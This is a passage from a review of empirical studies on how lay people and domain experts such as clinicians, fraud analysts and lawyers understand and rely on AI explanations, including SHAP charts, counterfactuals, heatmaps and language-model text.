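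Developers often score attribution maps by how well the highlighted area matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the study, these scores had at best a weak correlation (0.22) with how accurately people judged the labels, which casts doubt on the practice.

### Reading too much into an easy explanation

People can understand everything an explanation shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people for both understanding and unsupported conclusions. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Because the models were simple, every explanation described them accurately, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the presentation.

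Each participant saw four explanations, in random order:

- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's result changes with two of their features
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation.

For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For instance, the importance chart did not give the direction of each feature's effect, so it could not show whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk.

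Accuracy on the first kind of statement was 85% with the decision surface, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. For statements that went beyond the explanation, participants were most likely to recognise the limits of the counterfactual, but only 39% did so, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. They did significantly worse with the importance chart and the decision surface, which they had rated as the easiest to understand.

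With the importance chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. A warning meant to be read only by people who feel unsure would therefore miss many of those who need it. Printing the chart's limits next to it would be better, for example "This chart does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers your risk."

Prior knowledge may explain part of this apparent misreading. Most people have heard that a high body mass index increases the risk of diabetes, so participants might have agreed with the statement without inferring it from the chart. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to base their answers on the explanation, but had no group that judged the statements without one. The statements also differed between explanations, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

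The importance chart was global, so the experiment didn't test SHAP contributions for a single person. Those contributions show direction, so they would prevent the mistake about body mass index, although people can misread them in other ways. People also misread the counterfactual, tending to assume that the two features it mentioned were the most important.

### Adding context to feature contributions

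One response is to keep feature contributions and add the information that lay readers lack. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues tried this with car insurance in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (2022). Their 80 participants, who knew little about AI or insurance, had to advise a fictional customer about the price she had been quoted. The basic version of the website had a card for each feature, such as the car's model, showing how many euros it had added to or taken off the price, according to SHAP.

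A second version added context, with an introduction to how the system sets prices, a note from an insurance expert on why each feature matters, and a card making clear that Marianne's gender had no effect. A third version let people explore by sorting the cards, for example to put the features Marianne could change first, and by opening a page of the prices she would get with other values. A fourth version had both additions.

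| Version | Questions right (out of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Adding context and adding exploration both significantly increased satisfaction, but the version people liked most was not the one they understood best. Context raised the average number of right answers by about one, which fell just short of significance (p = .06), and exploration did not raise it.

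The test may have put exploration at a disadvantage. Its questions covered whether a feature affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for someone else. People could answer the first two from the basic cards. The exploration pages were most useful for finding out what she would pay if she changed something, which the questions didn't cover. Bove and colleagues also point to an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with the opposite result, in which interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. Bove and colleagues suspect that people expect so little openness from insurers that any extra information pleases them.

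The expert's notes are probably the most practical of these additions, because an organisation can write them once and show them to everyone. They are also global information. A note on why insurers care about a driver's age applies to all customers and helps a reader interpret one customer's feature contribution. The experiment was too small to show which of the three kinds of context helped most.

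### Explanations written as prose

Many people find a sentence easier to read than a chart, and software can turn SHAP contributions into sentences. If the sentence mentions a feature that the reader has never heard of, however, good prose will not make it clear. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, therefore changed the model instead of the wording. Their method has four steps:

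1. Ask members of the public to rate how well they understand each feature.
2. Rank the features by how much they help the model, and keep the most useful ones.
3. From these, choose the five that people understand best, and train the model on them alone.
4. Calculate SHAP contributions and insert them into a template. The sentence gives the prediction, then the features that support it, then any that count against it.

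Rossberg and colleagues trained models on features people understand to predict which customers would leave a phone company and which patients smoked. For comparison, they trained other models on the five most useful features, whether or not people understood them. They report that using familiar features reduced accuracy very little. Participants who rated explanations one at a time gave slightly higher scores to those with familiar features, but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw explanations from both models side by side preferred the one with familiar features significantly more often than chance.

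This approach doesn't hide anything the model uses, as a simplified summary can, because the model never receives the obscure features. A lender could use it to avoid giving reasons that applicants can't recognise. But the evaluation measured people's opinions of the explanations, not what they learned from them. Familiar features may encourage people to rely on their own assumptions, as they seem to have done with body mass index. The template also describes numerical features only as above or below average, so a patient would not learn whether a lower reading would change the prediction.

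Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, used language models to rewrite a predictive model's SHAP contributions without changing the predictive model. Their system, XstrAI, produces separate accounts of the same prediction for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It first puts the prediction, the contributions and the meaning of each feature into a fixed record. One language model then plans what to tell the reader, a second writes the text, and a third checks it against the record. If the third finds a fault, the system can revise the text up to twice.

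The model predicted a stroke for one patient, and an early draft of the explanation listed the patient's most influential features as reasons for the prediction. The list included high blood pressure and gender, whose negative contributions had pushed the prediction away from stroke. The checker caught the mistake and sent the draft back. Without this check, the error would have reached the patient, and few patients would have questioned it because high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor for stroke.

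Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 alternatives on predictions of diabetes and stroke, using language-model judges and a survey of the intended readers. XstrAI's texts for patients and clinicians outperformed all the alternatives. For data scientists, a single prompt that described the audience did better than XstrAI's three-model system.

These comparisons assess whether a text suits its audience and reflects the SHAP values, but a patient may prefer a text without understanding the prediction any better. Rewriting also can't add information missing from the record, which contains feature contributions but no counterfactuals. The checker rejects advice about treatment or lifestyle, which is sensible because a SHAP value is not evidence that changing a feature would improve someone's health. But a patient who wants to know what would lower her predicted risk won't find out from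 even the clearest text.

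## Experiments with doctors, analysts and other domain experts

Researchers have seldom tested whether experts do better with local or global explanations, because most of their studies use local ones. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies in which people assessed the explanations of a working AI system. The explanations were local in 69 of these studies, and only four studies used global explanations alone. Of the 274 papers on healthcare applications that the reviewers had found by May 2024, they rejected 84 for having no evaluation with users and another 18 for testing people who lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging predictions of breast cancer.

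The existing trials can therefore test only whether experts decide better with a local explanation than with the prediction alone, and whether the explanation helps them avoid being misled when the prediction is wrong. They can't settle whether Mehdiyev and Fettke were right to recommend local explanations for domain experts.

### Global explanations for improving a model

In *EXMOS*, one of the few experiments on global explanations, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked healthcare experts to improve a diabetes prediction model by changing its training data. The experts could drop a feature or limit its range, for example by leaving out patients over 80. They could also pick from a list of suspected data problems and let the software correct them. The system then retrained the model and updated its explanations.

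Each expert used one of three dashboards. The first described the model, with a SHAP chart of global feature importance and a list of the model's main decision rules. The second described the training data, with notable patterns, the spread of each feature and a data quality score. The third combined the two. Seventy experts took part in a quantitative study and 30 in a qualitative one.

People with the combined dashboard improved the model significantly more than the others, although they found the task more demanding. Explanations of the model alone did not give enough guidance on what to change, and the experts did not find global feature importance actionable. A ranking can show that the model relies on blood pressure, but not that some of the recorded readings are impossible. The chip factory engineers that Arya and colleagues describe could act on a list of important features because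 they controlled the pressures and acid concentrations on it.

All three dashboards gave global explanations, so the experiment provides no evidence that local explanations would have worked better. Improving a model is also a different task from treating a patient. Removing difficult patients from the data may even raise a model's accuracy without making it any better for an 85-year-old.

### Blood orders and the weight of advice

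*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports a more typical trial, with 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribe blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw a computer's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP contributions, or with SHAP contributions and a clinical interpretation. Each version covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any version.

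They measured how far the doctors moved towards the recommendation, a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (recommendation − first answer).

Suppose a surgeon first plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six, and she then orders five. The weight of advice is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept to two units and 1 if she had ordered six. The formula gives no result if her first answer already matches the recommendation.

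| Doctors | Recommendation alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (in earlier training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Senior doctors gave the recommendation the least weight when it came without an explanation, and increased that weight the most when it came with one. The change among fellows was not significant (p = .135). By department, the average weight rose from 0.43 to 0.83 among emergency doctors, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 among surgeons, which was not significant. These groups are small (the rounding of the averages implies 11 faculty members), so the differences between them are tentative.

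Weight of advice measures how far doctors move towards the advice, not whether they decide correctly. The surgeon's change from two units to five would score 0.75 whether the patient needed six units, making it an improvement, or only two, making it over-reliance. The trial also measured trust, satisfaction and usability, which can't distinguish the two cases either. Usability rose from 60.3 out of 100 for the bare recommendation to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the clinical interpretation. The trial is good evidence that clinical explanations persuade doctors, including senior ones, but it doesn't show that patients would get better blood orders.

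It is also unclear whether the clinical interpretation worked because it added medical meaning or because doctors liked having something to read. In experiments with members of the public and medical students, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that people rated another method's explanations above SHAP's for comprehension and trust. Once the researchers took format into account, the other method kept its advantage only when its explanations were text and SHAP's were charts, which suggests that participants mainly preferred text.

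### Reading SHAP values correctly

Clinicians can apparently learn to read SHAP values without much trouble. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the display of a sepsis diagnostic tool authorised by US regulators. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. In every assessment, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result, and all 30 preferred the display that included them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, several people found the chart's labels and units unclear at first, but a brief explanation helped.

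A nurse may correctly see that an abnormal blood test raised a patient's score and still not know whether the score is too high. Watson and colleagues' main outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding, so their study can't show whether anyone would diagnose sepsis more accurately. Chromik and colleagues' lay participants also felt they understood a model after seeing SHAP values, but many changed their minds when they had to predict its output.

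### Advice from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians who can read a model's explanation notice when the model has used a bad reason. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

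The clinicians first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of them also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
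|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the model was biased, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). Even a 7.2-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

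The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the heatmap highlights bones, whose density reveals age, and areas outside the lungs. Anyone who understood the heatmap could see the bias, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

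This experiment is the strongest evidence here that local explanations do not reliably protect experts from a model's bias, because it was large and used random assignment. But it tested heatmaps, which show which parts of an image influenced the prediction without showing what the model detected there. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is using age. A list of feature contributions would have named age, which might have made the bias easier to notice. It might also have made the prediction more convincing, because older people get pneumonia more often.

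### Small gains and missing tests

Other trials in medical imaging have found that explanations add little benefit beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

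In a counter-example from dermatology, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = .013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its classifications in text and marks the relevant regions of the image. Specialists may find reasons in their own terms easier to check than an unlabelled heatmap, though neither study isolates this effect.

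Explanations can also affect some experts' judgement without changing experts' attitudes overall. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Lee, Freitas and colleagues, 2022) found that adding explanations to a clinical recommendation made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or understanding, but it also reported confirmation bias in a sizeable group of participants. A doctor who already agrees with a recommendation may take the explanation as further proof, even though it describes the model and adds no new facts about the patient.

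Some experiments could not have detected this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases where the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge.

### Sonographers who reacted differently

An explanation can help one expert and mislead another, and averages can hide this difference. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate foetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, with a model's estimate, and with the estimate and an explanation. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, so the explanation consisted of similar images and heatmaps.

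The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not significant, and practice could have contributed to it because the explanations always came last. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. However, they had not trained to estimate age by eye and might be more accurate at their usual work.

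Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times. They counted over-reliance when a clinician used the model's estimate although her own was better, and under-reliance when she ignored a better estimate from the model. All other cases counted as appropriate reliance, which rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the increase was not significant. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

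Individual reactions varied widely. Explanations raised one clinician's agreement with the model from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%, while two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some people's estimates got worse. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). This is unusual, because in most experiments people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. But with ten participants, one or two could have produced the correlation, and participants gave the ratings afterwards. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would have to test its own staff to find out.

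The explanations made people slightly more confident in their estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model or the weight they gave its advice (0.65 before, 0.71 after). By the end, the clinicians were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice than at the start.

### Fraud analysts

Fraud analysts decide whether to approve suspicious payments, and their mistakes cost money. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave analysts real transactions and a fraud model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and feature contributions from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

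Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. With any of the three explanation methods, they were more accurate than with the model's score alone, but less accurate than with only the data. Without the data-only stage, the explanations would have looked like a clear success. A company with thousands of payments to review might still accept slightly worse decisions if they were much faster.

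Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) modified this experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They removed simplifications that had made the original less like the real job, and accounted for the money at stake in each decision, since approving a fraudulent £5,000 payment costs more than approving one for £5. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. The original finding in favour of SHAP and LIME therefore depended on details of the design, even though it came from real analysts working on real data. Experiments with invented cases and crowd workers are even less like the real job.

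### Language-model explanations for lay people

Language models can justify a prediction in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heatmap but may be harder to doubt. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, others similar images with the same label, and others an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

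| Help | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text made people more likely to accept the classifier's answer, whether or not it was correct. It did significantly more harm than the bare prediction when the classifier was wrong (p = .035). People shown the text still had the largest overall gain because the classifier was usually right, although the four groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy. If these effects held for a weaker classifier, the text would do worse than the bare prediction once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. Accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary visit to a doctor as equal mistakes, although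 the missed melanoma is far more serious.

GPT-4V wrote reasons for an answer that another model had already given, so its text could not show why that model had gone wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay reader has no way of knowing how much asymmetry is normal. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely included invented signs of disease but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

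People were poor judges of these text explanations. When the classifier was right, the text's advantage over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated low-quality. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

### Language-model explanations for doctors

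The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs, most of them showing one of four skin conditions, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the language-model text, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = .268).

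Wrong suggestions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says the persuasive effect fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

The comparison with lay people exaggerates this protection. A doctor who would have got a case wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by copying a wrong suggestion. Lay participants were right about 70% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, so their accuracy could drop much more than the doctors' could. A fairer measure would be how often each group switched to the AI's wrong answer.

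Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They classed people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students (p = .037). But this definition also includes people who ignored the AI and couldn't find the answer themselves. Each person saw only two or three cases with wrong suggestions, so someone who is right 11.5% of the time would usually get none of them right. The students' result may therefore reflect weaker diagnostic skill as much as greater deference.

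The text may also have helped physicians recognize when they were likely to be wrong, which would let them ask a specialist. With it, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08).

Timing also seemed to matter. Some participants committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first. Among physicians who read the language-model text, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so the case for making doctors decide first rests on preserving their independent judgement.

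### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Radiologists seem to have benefited more from written reasoning, though part of the benefit came from better advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's diagnostic quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. GPT-4 produced both the diagnoses and the explanations.

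| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | Wrong advice followed when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (p = .001) | 30.4% |

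Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning let radiologists check each step and reject mistakes. The last column does not support this, because radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as the diagnosis-only group. They followed correct advice slightly more often.

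They also received correct advice more often, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers. Spitzer and colleagues tried to control for this in two ways. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = .016), but it was not significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The second check is cleaner but leaves fewer cases, so a modest benefit remains possible. An experiment could isolate it by fixing the diagnosis for each case and varying only the accompanying text.

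Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses usually accepted its first entry, even when it was wrong. The list might have been meant to help them consider several possibilities, as doctors are taught to do so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, and the researchers expect that a list could become more useful as models make fewer mistakes.

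## Interviews, surveys and deployed systems

In experiments, researchers decide which explanations people see. Interviews, surveys and field studies give a better idea of which explanations people ask for and which ones organisations use, but they rarely measure whether those explanations improve decisions.

### Early deployments

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanations. They interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them.

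Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model, to help them find faults before releasing it. Feature contributions were the most common form, usually as Shapley values. None of the people interviewed had deployed a global explanation, though some had studied them in research. However, engineers who ranked features by their average SHAP values may not have counted that as a global explanation, because Bhatt and colleagues' examples are things like simplified copies of a model and typical cases.

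The study lists eight deployed uses of explanations. Five were for engineers, including the only one that used counterfactuals. The other three showed feature contributions to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None were for the people being decided about, such as loan applicants.

The organisations judged all eight by mathematical properties. They tested the three that domain experts used for completeness. SHAP satisfies completeness by definition, so passing this test does not show whether it helps a loan officer notice a bad loan.

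Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Some explanations took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation might reveal private data. Explanations also often conflicted with what domain experts believed, so some organisations had an expert check them before users saw them. This check would catch nonsensical explanations, but it could also remove an accurate explanation of a flawed model.

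More recent figures from medicine suggest that many people still use AI at work without explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a small survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals, of whom only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. The issue affects many doctors. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians were using some form of machine learning by late 2024.

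### Legal experts on credit explanations

*The explanation dialogues* showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions and asked how well the explanations met the requirements of the GDPR. The study drew on nine valid questionnaires and interviews with six legal professionals.

Most of the experts found local SHAP at least somewhat helpful for understanding the decision, while some found global SHAP unhelpful. This makes sense because a global ranking can be misleading about a single refusal, as it was for Bob.

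Although the explanations were "helpful to some degree", the experts found them hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers could not say that any of them complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let applicants exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

The study summarises guidance from the EU's former advisory body on data protection, which recommends telling people which categories of data a company uses, why the company considers them relevant and how it builds a profile from them. A SHAP chart can show that length of employment lowered a score, but someone at the bank has to write down why the bank thinks it matters.

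A sample of nine lawyers can reveal gaps like these, but it is too small to show how common each opinion is. An applicant without legal training might also find the same charts harder to use or want something else from them.

### What clinicians prefer

Researchers who develop explanations for medicine seldom ask clinicians about them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

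*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 15 German professionals: 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. They looked at a prototype that used seven blood measurements to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Each person saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an anchor.

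Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, two chose the anchor and one chose the counterfactuals. They liked that they could read the bars and colours quickly once an interviewer had explained SHAP values. Some also wanted information that SHAP doesn't provide, namely the normal range for each measurement and how it had changed over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading.

Six people misread the counterfactuals as measurements taken over time. Others understood them but objected to the changes in them. One was a lower level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that doctors can't influence directly. Another was a higher haemoglobin level, which one cardiologist worried might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

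Ten people thought the anchor, a rule with only two measurements, was too simple to add much. Several said it contained only what they already knew.

The ranking may partly reflect a preference for charts, since the counterfactuals were a table of numbers and the anchor was a sentence. Everyone also saw only one patient. More worryingly, nine of the 15 commented favourably on what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the prediction's accuracy. SHAP values contain no information about accuracy, because they add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. An implausible reason might make a doctor suspicious, but ten people said this explanation matched their clinical judgement. A wrong prediction based on the same blood marker could have looked just as convincing.

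Brown and colleagues found a similar preference among 39 nurses and physicians at two US health systems. The study's model predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five invented patients, participants listed the five features they considered most important. They then saw feature contributions, a counterfactual and an anchor in random order, and could revise their list after each one.

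Feature contributions had the strongest positive effects on trust, understanding and which features people considered important. The revised lists are better evidence than ratings alone, because they show that explanations changed how clinicians thought about a patient. But the contributions covered an average of 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two explanations, and always included every feature that the others mentioned. They may have had more influence because they contained more information. The model also rated all five patients as high risk, and a doctor had confirmed that they would look high risk, so the study can't show what happens when the model wrongly rates a patient as high risk.

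Nearly half of Brown and colleagues' participants wanted several types of explanation together, and eight of the 15 German professionals also favoured a combination. A common suggestion was to show SHAP first and let doctors open the counterfactuals when they needed more detail. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh each judged three cases and preferred a combined explanation in 30 of their 42 responses. Jung (2026) also recommends layered explanations for intensive care, adapted to each person's role.

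Interviewees can ask for more information without having to spend time reading it during a shift. When Radensky and colleagues gave people both local and global explanations of a recommendation tool, some forgot about the local ones or rarely used them.

### Guidance for action

Clinicians also ask for information that no explanation of the model would contain. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it in their normal work. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more.

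A feature contribution may show that a patient's risk score is high because of her creatinine level, but a doctor still has to decide whether to call her in, repeat the test or wait. A hospital could help by adding a protocol for each level of risk. These protocols would not depend on the method used to explain the score.

Clinicians who want guidance on individual patients can also use global information about a tool. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews by Cai and colleagues about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the tool's accuracy and its general properties, such as its training data. A pathologist who knows that a tool was trained on few samples prepared the way her laboratory prepares them has reason to check its answers more carefully.

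### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Data scientists told Krishna and colleagues that they often saw explanation methods disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units how they would respond to such disagreements. The study used a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate.

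The participants saw two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method's three factors didn't include it. For the other patient, both methods included the vital sign that later triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned about these differences as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a reason to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew, which explains why they were less worried than a data scientist might be. A nurse who will examine the patient anyway doesn't need an exact account of the model. A refused loan applicant can't check the model's answer this way, so conflicting explanations could do her more harm.

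Their tolerance also depended on the prediction being correct, which it always was in the interviews because Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose such cases. In practice, a nurse who sees two conflicting explanations doesn't yet know whether the alert is accurate. She might take the conflict as a warning, or she might pick the explanation that fits her first impression.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and become less important as people gain experience with it. This is a plausible prediction, but they did not observe it. They interviewed each person once, and none of the decision tools participants had used at work was driven by AI. Three participants had no experience of computer-based decision tools.

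### Trust ratings and accuracy

Six of the Australian clinicians said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) suggests a different order. In that study, 275 Spanish health professionals rated their trust in AI systems described in 16 short scenarios. Explainability had a large effect on the ratings (coefficient 0.63), while the system's stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). A familiar interface and agreement among colleagues had slightly larger effects than explainability.

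The comparison depends on how much accuracy varied between the scenarios, and rating a described system is different from using one. Still, it is a good reason not to choose an explanation by whether it increases trust. If clinicians' trust depends much more on whether a model comes with an explanation than on how accurate it is, a hospital could increase trust in a poor model by adding charts.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around part of the image together with a written report. When shown false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them across all the explanation methods. Physicians can therefore want explanations, receive them and still accept wrong diagnoses. This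 doesn't prove that the explanations were to blame, because some participants might have trusted the same diagnoses without them.

Alamoudi (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, surveyed 60 members of the public about a proposed system for analysing patients' reviews of healthcare providers. About 84% thought it important to understand why the system classified a review as it did, and about 82% said explanations would increase their trust.

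Patients and doctors may prefer different forms of explanation, however. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This fits the idea that patients want to know what could have turned out differently. But a patient could mistake a change in the model's inputs for medical advice, as the German cardiologist feared.

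### A nurse-scheduling system in use

Field studies can show how people use explanations once the novelty has worn off. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese hospital. Managers scheduled shifts by hand in the first half of 2023, and a new system did so in the second half.

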